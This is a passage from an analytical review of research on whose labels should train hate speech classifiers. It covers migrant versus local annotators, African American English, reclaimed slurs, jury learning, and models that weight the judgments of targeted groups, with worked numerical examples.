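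Akhtar and colleagues took the majority vote within each group and trained a separate copy of BERT on each group's majority labels. They trained a third copy, the baseline, on labels from all six annotators. Finally, they combined the two group models into an "Inclusive" classifier, which flags a tweet if either model does. They used about 952 tweets for training and 168 for testing.

The published accuracy and macro-averaged precision, recall and F1 are all consistent with a test set of 18 hateful and 150 harmless tweets, so the counts behind these scores can be calculated.

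| Model | Macro-F1 | F1 for hateful tweets alone | Hateful tweets flagged (of 18) | Harmless tweets flagged (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (all six) | 0.684 | 0.46 | 11 | 19 |
| Locals | 0.514 | 0.09 | 1 | 3 |
| Migrants | 0.736 | 0.57 | 17 | 25 |
| Inclusive | 0.730 | 0.56 | 17 | 26 |

The migrants' model found six more hateful tweets than the baseline and wrongly flagged six more harmless ones. The locals' model missed nearly all the hateful tweets. This is hard to see from its macro-F1 because the model scored well on the harmless tweets, which were the great majority. A program that never flagged anything would have a macro-F1 of 0.47 and would label 89 per cent of the tweets correctly, more than any of the four models.

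In the hate speech test, the Inclusive classifier, which combines the models, flagged only one tweet that the migrants' model did not, and that tweet was harmless. The locals' model therefore contributed almost nothing in this test, although Akhtar and colleagues describe the combination as a way to "give voice" equally to all perspectives.

The migrants' model also beat the baseline on the other three labels, by 0.05 to 0.10 in macro-F1. Akhtar and colleagues write that the locals' model did better on stereotypes, and suggest that experts in linguistic annotation recognise implicit content more easily. But in their results, the migrants' model has the higher F1 score on stereotypes, 0.640 compared with 0.514 for the locals' model.

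### Whose labels formed the test set

Akhtar and colleagues used the same test set for every model on a given label, which improves on Waseem's comparison, where each model was tested against its own group's labels. In the test set, 18 of 168 tweets (10.7 per cent) are labelled hateful, close to the 9.5 per cent in the dataset labelled by all six annotators. The migrants alone would probably have called about a fifth of the tweets hateful, and the locals 5 per cent at most, so the test labels almost certainly came from all six together.

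But six annotators can tie, as they did on all 62 of these tweets. Akhtar and colleagues do not explain how they settled ties in this dataset. Leonardelli and colleagues chose a label at random for each tie when they prepared the data for their competition. A test set of 168 tweets would contain about nine of the 62 on average, enough to change the results considerably.

If a tie counted as "not hateful", perhaps nine of the 25 false alarms from the migrants' model were tweets that all three migrants considered hateful. If a tie counted as "hateful", those nine could make up half of the 18 tweets that the models had to find. The locals' model would have been unlikely to find them, since no local had flagged any of them. So the same predictions could show a much larger or smaller advantage for the migrants' model, depending on how ties were counted, which the paper doesn't state.

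Akhtar and colleagues themselves call it unfair to evaluate models of different perspectives on aggregated labels. Testing every model separately against the migrants' labels and the locals' labels would show a company how much each group would gain or lose from each filter. This would not settle which group was right, but it would keep the company from unknowingly favouring one group through its choice of test labels.

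The locals' model also had far fewer hateful examples to learn from. The locals' flagging rates and kappas imply that at least two of them agreed on a hateful label for no more than about 5 per cent of the tweets, which gave their model fifty or so hateful examples at most. The migrants' model had several times as many. With so few examples, a model can do well in training by labelling almost everything harmless, so the failure of the locals' model is weak evidence about whether the locals had understood the tweets.

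A fairer comparison would adjust the baseline to flag 42 tweets, as the migrants' model did, and then count how many of the 18 hateful ones it found. If it found 17, the only advantage of the migrants' labels would be that they made the model flag more tweets. If it found only 12 or 13, the labels would have helped the model choose which tweets to flag.

The results for offensiveness suggest another explanation, since even the locals' model beat the baseline, with a macro-F1 of 0.773 against 0.720. Training on any single group may help, because three annotators never tie and people who share a threshold give a model more consistent examples.

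### Six people and one small test

The advantage of the migrants' model over the baseline comes from six hateful tweets. Chance could easily account for part of this difference, both through the choice of test tweets and through training, since BERT's results vary with its random starting values.

In *Change My Mind*, Mastromattei, Basile and Zanzotto (2022) trained BERT ten times on each group's labels from the same dataset. The average macro-F1 was 0.38 for the locals' labels and 0.39 for the migrants', with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.19. In the original study, the model trained on the migrants' labels beat the baseline by 0.05. Mastromattei and colleagues used different training settings and their models performed badly, so these standard deviations probably overstate how unstable the original models were. Still, the 0.05 lead came from a single small test set and needs to be replicated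 before anyone relies on it.

Another model, built to show which parts of a sentence led it to label the sentence hateful, relied mainly on single words when trained on the migrants' labels. In a tweet demanding that Islam be kicked out of Britain, these included "kick" and "Islam". When trained on the locals' labels, the model relied more on longer phrases. A filter that reacts to the word "Islam" will flag many harmless posts by and about Muslims, whatever the migrants meant by their labels. However, this model's scores were also low, so the finding is only a reason to check for the problem.

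More training runs would not make up for having only six annotators. With three people in each group, one unusually strict or lenient person can change the group's average a good deal. The groups also differed in more than their exposure to anti-Muslim abuse. The locals were researchers used to annotating language, and Mastromattei and colleagues describe them as PhD students. They may habitually look for clear evidence before applying a label, especially when the guidelines ask what the writer intended. The migrants may also have differed from the locals in first language, politics or familiarity with British sarcasm. Even a difference that came from the migrants' background could reflect their religion, their experience of migration or both.

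Some researchers who reuse the dataset leave out the difference in training. Leonardelli and colleagues describe the locals only as "three other individuals". *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) has language models imitate the annotators, with prompts that distinguish the two groups by whether the annotator is a Muslim immigrant. Any effect of the locals' training will look like an effect of not being a Muslim immigrant. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) also gives models descriptions of the annotators, but it mentions that the locals were researchers. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) uses the data to test models that predict individual annotators' labels, a task that doesn't depend on knowing why they disagree.

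A researcher could separate the effects of background and training by adding migrants with annotation experience and locals without it. If the experienced migrants labelled like the other migrants, training would be a poor explanation for the difference between migrants and locals. Each group would need far more than three people, but they would not all have to label every tweet.

### When any one group can flag a post

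Akhtar, Basile and Patti introduced the Inclusive rule in an earlier study, *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection* (2020). They applied it to Waseem's tweets, which they divided into a sexism task and a racism task, and to Italian tweets that volunteers had labelled for homophobia. They did not know enough about the annotators' backgrounds to group them that way, so they split the annotators into the groups that gave the highest polarization index. The table shows averages over five training runs for the hateful class only.

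| Dataset | Baseline precision | Baseline recall | Baseline F1 | Inclusive precision | Inclusive recall | Inclusive F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 0.812 | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.665 | 0.939 | 0.778 |
| Racism | 0.852 | 0.194 | 0.312 | 0.532 | 0.612 | 0.542 |
| Homophobia | 0.415 | 0.231 | 0.273 | 0.302 | 0.502 | 0.367 |

On the racism data, recall rose from .194 with the baseline to .612 with the Inclusive classifier, while precision fell from .852 to .532. Only 100 of the 6,361 tweets were racist, so each test set contained about 20 of them. The baseline found about four, with less than one false alarm per run. The Inclusive classifier found about 12, with around 11 false alarms. Most people would accept that trade-off if a moderator reviewed every flag, but fewer would if the filter removed posts automatically. The exact figures are uncertain because precision varied between runs,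 with a standard deviation of about 0.15 for both models.

These gains are not evidence for giving a marginalised group more weight. The racism data had four annotators per tweet, and Waseem's activists counted as one of them. Akhtar and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Cohen's kappa, which compares two annotators, so each group must have had two, and one must have paired the activists with a crowd worker. The improvement came from combining two models that made different mistakes and flagging every tweet that either one flagged. On the sexism data, one group's model reached an F1 of 0.802 alone, and adding the other group's model reduced it to 0.778.

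Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is, by construction, biased towards flagging. Adding a model can never remove a flag, so recall and the number of false alarms can only rise or stay the same. The problem gets worse as a developer includes more groups.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and each group has a model that catches 60 per cent of them and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the rest. Suppose also that the models make their mistakes independently.

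| Groups that can flag | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 294 | 29% |
| 2 | 168 | 579 | 22% |
| 3 | 187 | 856 | 18% |
| 5 | 198 | 1,384 | 13% |
| 10 | 200 | 2,573 | 7% |

Adding a second group catches 48 more hateful posts and raises 285 more false alarms. Going from five groups to ten catches only two more hateful posts but raises nearly 1,200 more false alarms, because almost all the hateful posts have already been caught while many harmless ones can still be flagged. Real models share some of their mistakes, so false alarms would usually grow more slowly. But models that flag mostly the same posts also add less recall, as the Brexit test showed.

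A developer could hold the total at 294 false alarms by making every model flag fewer posts. With ten groups, each model could wrongly flag only about 0.3 per cent of harmless posts instead of 3 per cent. Each model would also miss more of the hatred aimed at its own group, so adding a group would reduce protection for the others.

Letting each group's model flag only posts about that group would be better. A post about Muslims, for example, would go to the model trained on Muslims' labels. Adding a tenth group would then have little effect on posts about the other nine. The system would have to work out whom each post is about, which is hard when the insult is indirect, and a post about Muslim women would still go to two models. But this restriction fits the reason for amplification better than the Inclusive rule does, since nobody has argued that Western researchers' labels alone should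 be enough to get a tweet about Muslims flagged.

Even with this restriction, a group could only add flags, which is no help if the filter is removing its members' own harmless posts.

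## Dialect and reclaimed slurs: when the affected group flags less

If a filter keeps removing harmless posts by members of a group, those members may be the first to notice the mistake, so giving their labels more weight could reduce the number of posts removed. Researchers have looked for this effect mainly in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, and in reclaimed slurs, which the people they once targeted now use among themselves.

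### A dialect that crowd workers call offensive

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared the scores that Perspective, a toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, gave to phrases with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6 per cent. "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary way to say this in African American English, scored 95 per cent.

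To see where such errors come from, they examined two collections of tweets, about 25,000 in one and 100,000 in the other, that crowd workers had labelled for earlier studies. They estimated how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect from its words, using a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and census figures for those locations. Tweets that were more likely to be in the dialect were also more likely to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The correlations with hate speech labels were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14. If the workers were mistaken, they mostly mistook the dialect for rudeness rather than hatred, which supports asking about the two separately, as Cercas Curry and colleagues propose.

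Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection. The table shows each classifier's errors on other tweets from the same collection, measured against the crowd's labels.

| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Smaller collection: wrongly passed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Larger collection: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
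| Larger collection: wrongly passed as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

The real rates of false alarms are probably higher than measured. If workers wrongly labelled many dialect tweets offensive, a classifier that repeats their mistakes is counted as correct.

An experiment with 1,351 tweets tested whether workers would label differently if they knew more about the author. One group saw only the text, another also learned which dialect the tweet was probably in, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said 42.5 per cent of the dialect tweets could offend someone. This fell to 33.1 per cent among workers given the dialect and 30.1 per cent among those told to consider race. The share that workers found offensive themselves fell from 26.9 to 18.0 per cent when they were told to consider race, but the smaller fall among those given the dialect was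 not significant.

Three quarters of these workers were white, so the result fits Dror's view that outsiders can learn much of what insiders know. But Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, ran a similar check on five collections of tweets, including the one Waseem's activists had labelled. They trained a simple classifier on each collection and applied it to tweets by people whose language closely matched that of Black or white Americans, according to the same dialect model. Every classifier flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often for at least one kind of abuse. The gap was widest for a classifier trained on crowd workers' labels, which flagged 17.3 per cent of Black-aligned tweets and 6.5 per cent of white-aligned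 tweets as offensive. The classifier trained on the activists' labels flagged 2.3 per cent of Black-aligned tweets and 1.2 per cent of white-aligned tweets as sexist.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may have biases similar to those of crowd workers. The ratio is nearly two to one, but the gap is only about one tweet in a hundred, compared with eleven in a hundred for the crowd-trained classifier. The activists had also seen hardly any tweets with the n-word in either spelling, so they had little chance to show what they knew about its use. Davidson and colleagues ran the classifiers on unlabelled tweets, and they accept that some of the difference could reflect different rates of real abuse.

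They tried to allow for this by comparing tweets that shared a keyword. The n-word spelled with a final "a" is common and usually friendly among African Americans, while the "er" spelling is generally a racist insult. One crowd-trained classifier labelled more than 99 per cent of tweets with the "a" spelling "hate speech" or "offensive", in both groups. The racial gap nearly disappears because the classifier flags almost all of these tweets. But the word appears 15 times as often in black-aligned tweets, so Black users would lose far more posts.

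### Race, dialect and beliefs about racism

Neither study compared the labels of Black and white annotators. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) made that comparison in two studies. In one, 641 Americans answered questions about their beliefs and rated 15 posts: five expressing prejudice against Black people, five in African American English and five with swear words. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, with two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rating each post.

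In the larger group of people, those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the prejudiced posts less offensive. The correlation was −0.51, enough to account for about a quarter of the variation between annotators. Race mattered less. Black annotators rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 out of 5 on average and white annotators at 3.59, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations.

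Black and white annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the dialect posts, although Sap and colleagues had expected a difference. Annotators' racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating these posts as racist, and none of the measured beliefs predicted offensiveness ratings. In the study with more posts, some of which contained slurs or swear words, conservatives rated the dialect posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The difference was largest for posts with the "a" spelling of the n-word.

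Doubling the weight of Black annotators' labels would therefore have done little to improve the labelling of dialect in these studies. Part of the reason may be that race is a poor measure of who knows the dialect, since many African Americans seldom or never use it and some white people do. A project that wanted annotators who know the dialect would do better to ask them whether they speak it, or to test them on phrases such as "his ass". It could also select annotators by their beliefs about racism, but that would largely mean choosing the labels in advance.

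### African American and LGBTQ raters

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), from Google and Jigsaw, is the largest comparison of this kind. Three pools of Americans rated 25,500 comments from news sites. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ and the control pool as neither. Each comment received five ratings from each pool. A third of the comments came from a search for mentions of African Americans and another third from a search for mentions of LGBTQ people.

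The table gives each pool's odds of applying a label relative to the control pool's. A figure above 1 means the pool was more likely than the control pool to apply the label.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Identity attack | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

LGBTQ raters flagged slightly more comments than the control pool on every label. African American raters flagged more identity attacks, profanity and threats but fewer insults. Most of these differences are tiny. For example, if a control rater had a 10 per cent chance of calling a comment an identity attack, an LGBTQ rater's chance would be about 11 per cent.

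On the comments where the pools disagreed most, the difference reversed and the control pool flagged more. The African American and control pools' average toxicity ratings differed by at least a full point on a four-point scale for about one comment in eight. The control pool considered 7.2 per cent of these comments toxic, and the African American pool 4.5 per cent. In the LGBTQ comparison, theGoyal study's figures were 6.6 per cent for the control pool and 5.3 per cent for the LGBTQ pool. Goyal and colleagues caution against reading these percentages as statistically significant. Still, a group can flag slightly more on average and also object to some of the flags that other people raise. Giving the group's ratings the same weight on every comment would hide this.

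The design probably understates how much group membership affects ratings. The odds cover all the comments, so an African American rater's view of a comment about gay people counts as much as their view of one about Black people. The recruiting company also chose candidates who scored best on a toxicity screening test, which would tend to favour people who already agreed with the test's makers.

### Slurs among the people they target

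Words with a hostile history can be friendly when members of a group use them with each other. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) reports that a toxicity detector, applied to tweets, scored many drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The paper draws on research into "mock impoliteness", the rough teasing that LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. The comparison shows that the scores depend heavily on rude vocabulary, since a white nationalist can write politely. It doesn't show how many individual tweets the detector got wrong.

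In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) started with tweets by non-binary people that contained a slur and did not seem hostile, but that Detoxify, another detector, scored as highly toxic. They turned these into 109 templates with a gap for the slur, and filled each gap with eight different words in turn, including "queer", "sissy" and "dyke". Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting posts, with two assigned to each. They judged each post twice, once assuming that its author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming that the author did not.

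The annotators judged 15.5 per cent of the posts harmful if an in-group member wrote them and 82.4 per cent harmful if an outsider did. The in-group posts they judged harmful mostly used the slur for somebody else. The annotators were less likely to judge an outsider's post harmful if it quoted the slur, discussed it or objected to its use.

Much of this gap comes from the annotators' instructions. Nine of the eleven tests for harm, including "uses a slur in a pejorative way", applied only if the author was an outsider. An annotator who followed them exactly would have had to label many hostile posts by in-group authors as not harmful. The figures therefore show how much the author's identity can change a label under such a rule, more than how much it would have changed these annotators' own opinions.

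### Members who disagree about the same word

The two annotators in Dorn's study agreed on 83 per cent of posts when they assumed the author was an in-group member, and on 69.5 per cent when they assumed the author was an outsider. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 cases in which one annotator chose "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so the final labels show less disagreement than there was between the annotators.

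*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* found far less agreement. Its 21 annotators, recruited through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers, labelled posts containing slurs for their own communities. Six labelled 100 posts with the n-word, six labelled 100 with a slur for gay men, and nine labelled 100 with "bitch". Without any training, they said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

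| Slur | Is the use derogatory? | Report it, if the author is in-group? | Report it, if the author is an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Slur for gay men | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| "Bitch" | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The −0.06 may look worse than it is, because alpha can fall to about zero when nearly everybody gives the same answer to nearly every post. The other figures are low too, probably because annotators lacked context and had real differences of opinion. One annotator thought the tweet "bitches want a lemonade moment so bad" was about Beyoncé, while another could make no sense of it and chose the opposite label. They might have agreed if they had seen the thread. More context would not have settled a disagreement described by a trans interviewee, who thought the slur for gay men belonged to gay men who are not trans and was therefore not a word for trans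 people to reclaim.

The different instructions probably explain much of the contrast with Dorn's study. Detailed guidelines also raised agreement sharply in Röttger's experiment. A group can label consistently if it has a rule to follow, but its labels then partly reflect the views of whoever wrote the rule.

This makes it risky to speak of "the community's label". A majority vote among six gay annotators discards the dissenters' answers, as any majority vote does, and those dissenters may be trans or from another country. A project could keep the full spread of answers and have people review the posts that divide the group. If it needs a single answer, the project should report which members gave it.

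Neither of these studies included annotators from outside the groups, so they can't show that members flag less than outsiders. The best evidence for that is still Suvarna's comparison of members and outsiders, which used machine-written posts.

### One slur, two posts and six policies

An annotator who reacts only to the word "dyke" will flag both of these invented posts: "Off to the dyke march with my wife" and "Get off this bus, you dyke". Someone who has been to a dyke march, a protest by lesbians who have reclaimed the word, will probably flag only the second.

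Suppose a platform receives 800 posts that reclaim the word, like the one about the march, and 200 that attack with it, like the one about the bus. Each lesbian annotator flags 90 per cent of the attacks and 20 per cent of the reclaimed uses, because some lesbians dislike the word whoever says it. Each outsider flags 95 per cent of the attacks and 70 per cent of the reclaimed uses. The rates are invented, and the annotators decide independently.

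| Who decides | Reclaimed uses removed (of 800) | Attacks missed (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five outsiders | 670 | 0 |
| Majority of one lesbian and four outsiders | 564 | 0 |
| The same panel, with her vote counting triple | 312 | 4 |
| Majority of five lesbians | 46 | 2 |
| Any one of five lesbians | 538 | 0 |
| Nobody, because the word is always allowed | 0 | 200 |

Giving lesbian annotators more weight here means removing fewer posts. Replacing the mixed panel with five lesbians saves 518 harmless posts and lets through about two more attacks. If one flag is enough to remove a post, most of the false alarms return, even though every annotator is a lesbian. A platform that wants to use the group's knowledge to protect its members' own posts has to let the group overrule flags as well as raise them.

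The assumption of independence leaves out a risk of using small panels. Suppose a fifth of lesbians object to every use of the word and the rest object to no reclaimed use. Each randomly chosen annotator still has a 20 per cent chance of flagging a reclaimed post, but if the same five people label everything, there is a 94 per cent chance that they remove none of the 800 reclaimed posts and a 6 per cent chance that they remove them all. Choosing a different panel for each post would avoid these extremes, but authors would find the decisions hard to predict.

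No panel of annotators can tell from the text alone whether a post such as "Dykes everywhere tonight" is hateful. It could come from a happy customer in a lesbian bar or a hostile passer-by outside, and the same label can't be right for both.

### How current models handle such posts

Dorn and colleagues tested three chatbot models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, which are now several generations old. When they gave GPT-3.5 only the definition and the post, its precision was 0.18 and its recall 0.97 on posts judged as the work of in-group authors. It would have flagged more than 80 of every hundred such posts, about 15 of which were harmful. When they also told it who the author was and showed it four worked examples, precision rose to 0.31 and recall fell to 0.90. That would cut the false alarms from nearly 70 to about 31 per hundred posts.

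The models seemed to do even worse on 464 posts whose wording showed that the author was in the group, for example by saying "us". The highest F1 score was 0.24, from Mistral. But the published recall figures imply that just 15 of these posts were harmful. Mistral found five of them and wrongly flagged only about 21 of the other 449, so its main failure was missing harmful posts. GPT-3.5, with no help, wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless posts.

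Newer studies have mostly tested older kinds of detector. *IYKYK* compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. Perspective scored all of these posts at 0.40 or higher, much as if every author were an outsider. For "bitch", the assumed author mattered much less, with gaps of 0.18 and 0.22.

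The detector Detoxify did better on *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, than on Dorn's reclaimed slurs, where its F1 was 0.25 for in-group authors and 0.59 for outsiders. But half of the slang examples were harmful, and F1 tends to be higher when harmful posts are common, so the slang itself may explain only part of the improvement.

Detecting reclaimed slurs is now a research task of its own. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes an entry in a multilingual competition on LGBTQ slurs, part of the Italian language technology evaluation campaign EVALITA 2026. Such a competition needs reference labels, so its organisers also have to decide whose judgment to use. In *IYKYK*, agreement between annotators (alpha) was at most 0.18 on whether and how a slur was reclaimed.

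These results are weak evidence about the chatbots of 2025 and 2026, which may not repeat GPT-3.5's mistakes. They may well recognise "fags" as British slang for cigarettes, or spot a song lyric that Perspective misclassified as an attack. But understanding the text better won't let them identify who wrote "Dykes everywhere tonight". A platform could try to infer the author's identity, but *IYKYK* opposes this because it would support surveillance. Asking authors to declare their identity would expose people who have reason to hide it, and would let hostile authors claim membership to avoid removal.

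## Models that predict what the targeted group would say

A platform often can't tell who wrote a post, but it can usually work out which group the post is about. A busy platform receives far more posts than a panel of that group's members could read, so researchers have trained models to predict how members would rate posts they haven't seen. Akhtar and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's labels, which works badly when a group has supplied few labels. Later models learn from all the annotators together and use information about each person to predict how their ratings differ.

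### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, proposed letting the operator of a filter choose whose judgment it imitates. They used a dataset in which five American annotators rated each of 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The 17,280 annotators had also stated their race, gender, politics and other characteristics. The method has four steps:

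1. A model predicts how each annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. It works much like a system that recommends films, combining what it has learned about the text, about the annotator's groups and about that annotator's own past ratings.
2. The operator describes who should fill each of 12 seats on a jury, for example "Black woman" or "conservative".
3. The software randomly picks annotators who fit the descriptions and averages their predicted ratings. It repeats this 100 times with new picks.
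4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. A comment counts as toxic if the verdict is 1 or more.

Taking the median keeps a few unusual juries from deciding the result. The operator can also see how often juries of the same make-up would have disagreed, so the method doesn't reduce two Black women with different opinions to one "Black women's view".

The software can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose six seats go to men, with an average predicted rating of 0.6, and six to women, with an average of 1.3. The jury's average is 0.95, so the comment passes. Moving one seat from the men to the women raises the average to 1.01, and the filter flags the comment. This shows the operator that the decision depends almost entirely on who is on the jury. The jury's make-up can also vary with the topic, so that women get more seats when a comment is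 about women.

Gordon and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the ratings annotators had given to comments held back from training. An ordinary classifier, which predicts one rating per comment for everybody, missed individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 points on average, while jury learning missed them by 0.61. The improvement was greatest for Black annotators, for whom the ordinary classifier was least accurate. Jury learning reduced the error for them from 1.12 to 0.65, and for Asian annotators from 0.83 to 0.62.

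Researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to fill the 12 seats on a jury, and could analyse the choices of 16. The moderators gave about three quarters of the seats to people who were not white, 2.9 times their share in the original dataset, where 74 per cent of annotators were white. Most moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments had targeted.

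The moderators' juries changed an average of 13.6 per cent of the ordinary classifier's decisions, counting changes in either direction. The changed decisions were mostly about contentious comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4 per cent of the time on comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2 per cent on the rest.

The 13.6 per cent figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a different jury, because the comparison also changed the type of model. For the same raters, jury learning predicted the average of ten ratings with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier, so some decisions would have changed regardless of who was on the jury. Comparing the moderators' juries with juries that matched the original dataset, using jury learning to predict the ratings of both, would isolate the effect of the choice.

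The method also shifts control from the majority of annotators to whoever picks the jurors. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picks racist jurors will get a racist filter, and they recommend publishing each jury's make-up. That would at least let people object to the selection, whereas under majority vote users seldom learn who the annotators were.

### Finding the target group automatically

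*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) presents a system that automatically identifies the group a comment targets, because an operator may not recognise the target or may favour jurors who will confirm the operator's own opinion. One module predicts whom a text may harm, and another predicts how each annotator would rate it.

The first module is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on posts with known targets. Given the flower post, it would output "women", and the software would then look for annotators who described themselves as female. The second module receives the post and a description of one annotator in plain sentences. The description includes her age, race, education and politics, along with her answers to a short survey about which kinds of site she uses, whether anyone has targeted her with toxic comments, and whether she thinks such comments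 are a problem. The module uses the post and the description to predict her rating, and it does the same for every other annotator.

Suppose a model predicts that two women would rate a post 2.1 and 1.5, and that three men would rate it 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 (the figures are invented). The average of all five is 0.9, so a filter with a threshold of 1 would let the post through, even though the women's average is 1.8. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using such a gap to flag a label as possibly mistaken or to send the post to a human moderator.

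They tested the system on the same comments as Gordon and colleagues. The table gives average errors, first for all annotators and then only for those in the group a comment targeted. The baseline uses only the text.

| What the model predicts | All: baseline | All: with demographics and survey | Target group: baseline | Target group: with demographics and survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
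| Average rating | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance among raters | 1.16 | 0.78 | 1.69 | 1.22 |

Variance is the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean. It is 0 if everyone gives the same rating and 2 if five people give 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. An error of 0.78 is therefore still large, although it is a third smaller than the baseline's. Predicting variance helps identify posts that members of the target group are likely to disagree about, which deserve a closer look.

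The figures for the target group are less certain than those for all annotators. The data didn't record whom each comment targeted, so the test relied on the first module's guesses. Fleisig and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand. The module named exactly the right groups for 58 per cent of the comments and at least one right group for 81 per cent. For the rest, it named no right group, so the system predicted the ratings of the wrong people. A third of the groups it missed were defined by race, more than any other kind.

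Ratings by some frequently targeted groups were also hard to predict. Prediction errors for transgender annotators were among the largest, at more than 1.24 points for an individual rating. On a five-point scale, that is often enough to change "not toxic" to "toxic" or the reverse.

### Linking annotators' groups to target groups

*A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, November 2026) presents a model that needs no information about annotators beyond the group each belongs to. MTL stands for multi-task learning, in which one model learns several related tasks at once. Here each task is to predict how one group of annotators judges posts about one target group, such as how Asian annotators judge posts about Black people.

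With four annotator groups and four target groups, there are 16 such tasks, and some have very few examples. Gupta and colleagues give the model one component for each annotator group and one for each target group, so it has eight components instead of 16. With 20 groups on each side, it would have 40 instead of 400.

The model first turns the post *x* into a list of numbers, *h*(*x*). It adds an adjustment *u* for the annotator's group *a* and an adjustment *v* for the target group *t*:

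*z* = *h*(*x*) + *u*<sub>a</sub> + *v*<sub>t</sub>

Two small classifiers then score *z*, one for the annotator's group and one for the target group, and the model adds their scores. Because *z* already reflects whom the post is about, the classifier for Asian annotators can learn that they judge posts about Asian people differently from posts about others. During training, each label changes only the shared parts of the model and the parts for the two groups involved.

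The model makes a separate prediction for each group of annotators, and whoever runs the filter chooses how much weight each group gets. The weights can depend on which group the post targets. The table shows how much the weights can change the result for an invented post about Asian people. The predicted chance that an annotator would call the post toxic is 70 per cent for Asian annotators, 50 for Black, 40 for Latino and 30 for white.

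| Weighting | Weighted chance that the post is toxic | Decision at 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's share of the labels in the study's main dataset (76 per cent white) | 36% | Passes |
| The same weight for every group | 48% | Passes |
| Half for Asian annotators, the rest shared equally | 55% | Flagged |
| Asian annotators only | 70% | Flagged |

If Asian annotators saw nothing wrong with a post that others flagged, the same weights would remove the flag instead of adding one. This is an advantage over Akhtar's Inclusive rule, under which a group can only add flags. Removing flags would help with dialect and some reclaimed slurs, although the model still has no information about the post's author. Gupta and colleagues suggest adding the author's group in future work.

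In their experiments, they gave all the weight to annotators from the target group. They compared the model with one that considers only the target, and with a simplified version of Fleisig's approach that adds the annotator's group to the text but leaves out the survey answers. F1 is averaged over the four groups. The recall gap is the difference in recall between the groups whose toxic posts the model finds most and least often.

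| Model | F1, target known | F1, target detected by software | Recall gap, target known | Recall gap, target detected by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Simplified Fleisig | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Target only | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The gains are substantial, but even when the model is given the target group, its recall is only 0.70 for posts about Black people and 0.53 for posts about Asian people. It therefore misses almost half the posts about Asian people that Asian annotators called toxic.

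Gupta and colleagues say the approach centres the perspective of people at risk of harm. The main dataset has 11,438 cases in which an annotator judged a post about their own group. White annotators judging posts about white people account for 7,825 of them, or 68 per cent, and Asian annotators judging posts about Asian people for only 621. The argument for amplification concerns groups with less social power, though white people can also be targets of abuse. Averaging F1 over the groups keeps the white majority from dominating the score, but it can't make up for the shortage of Asian annotators' labels. A typical test set would contain only about 125 of them.

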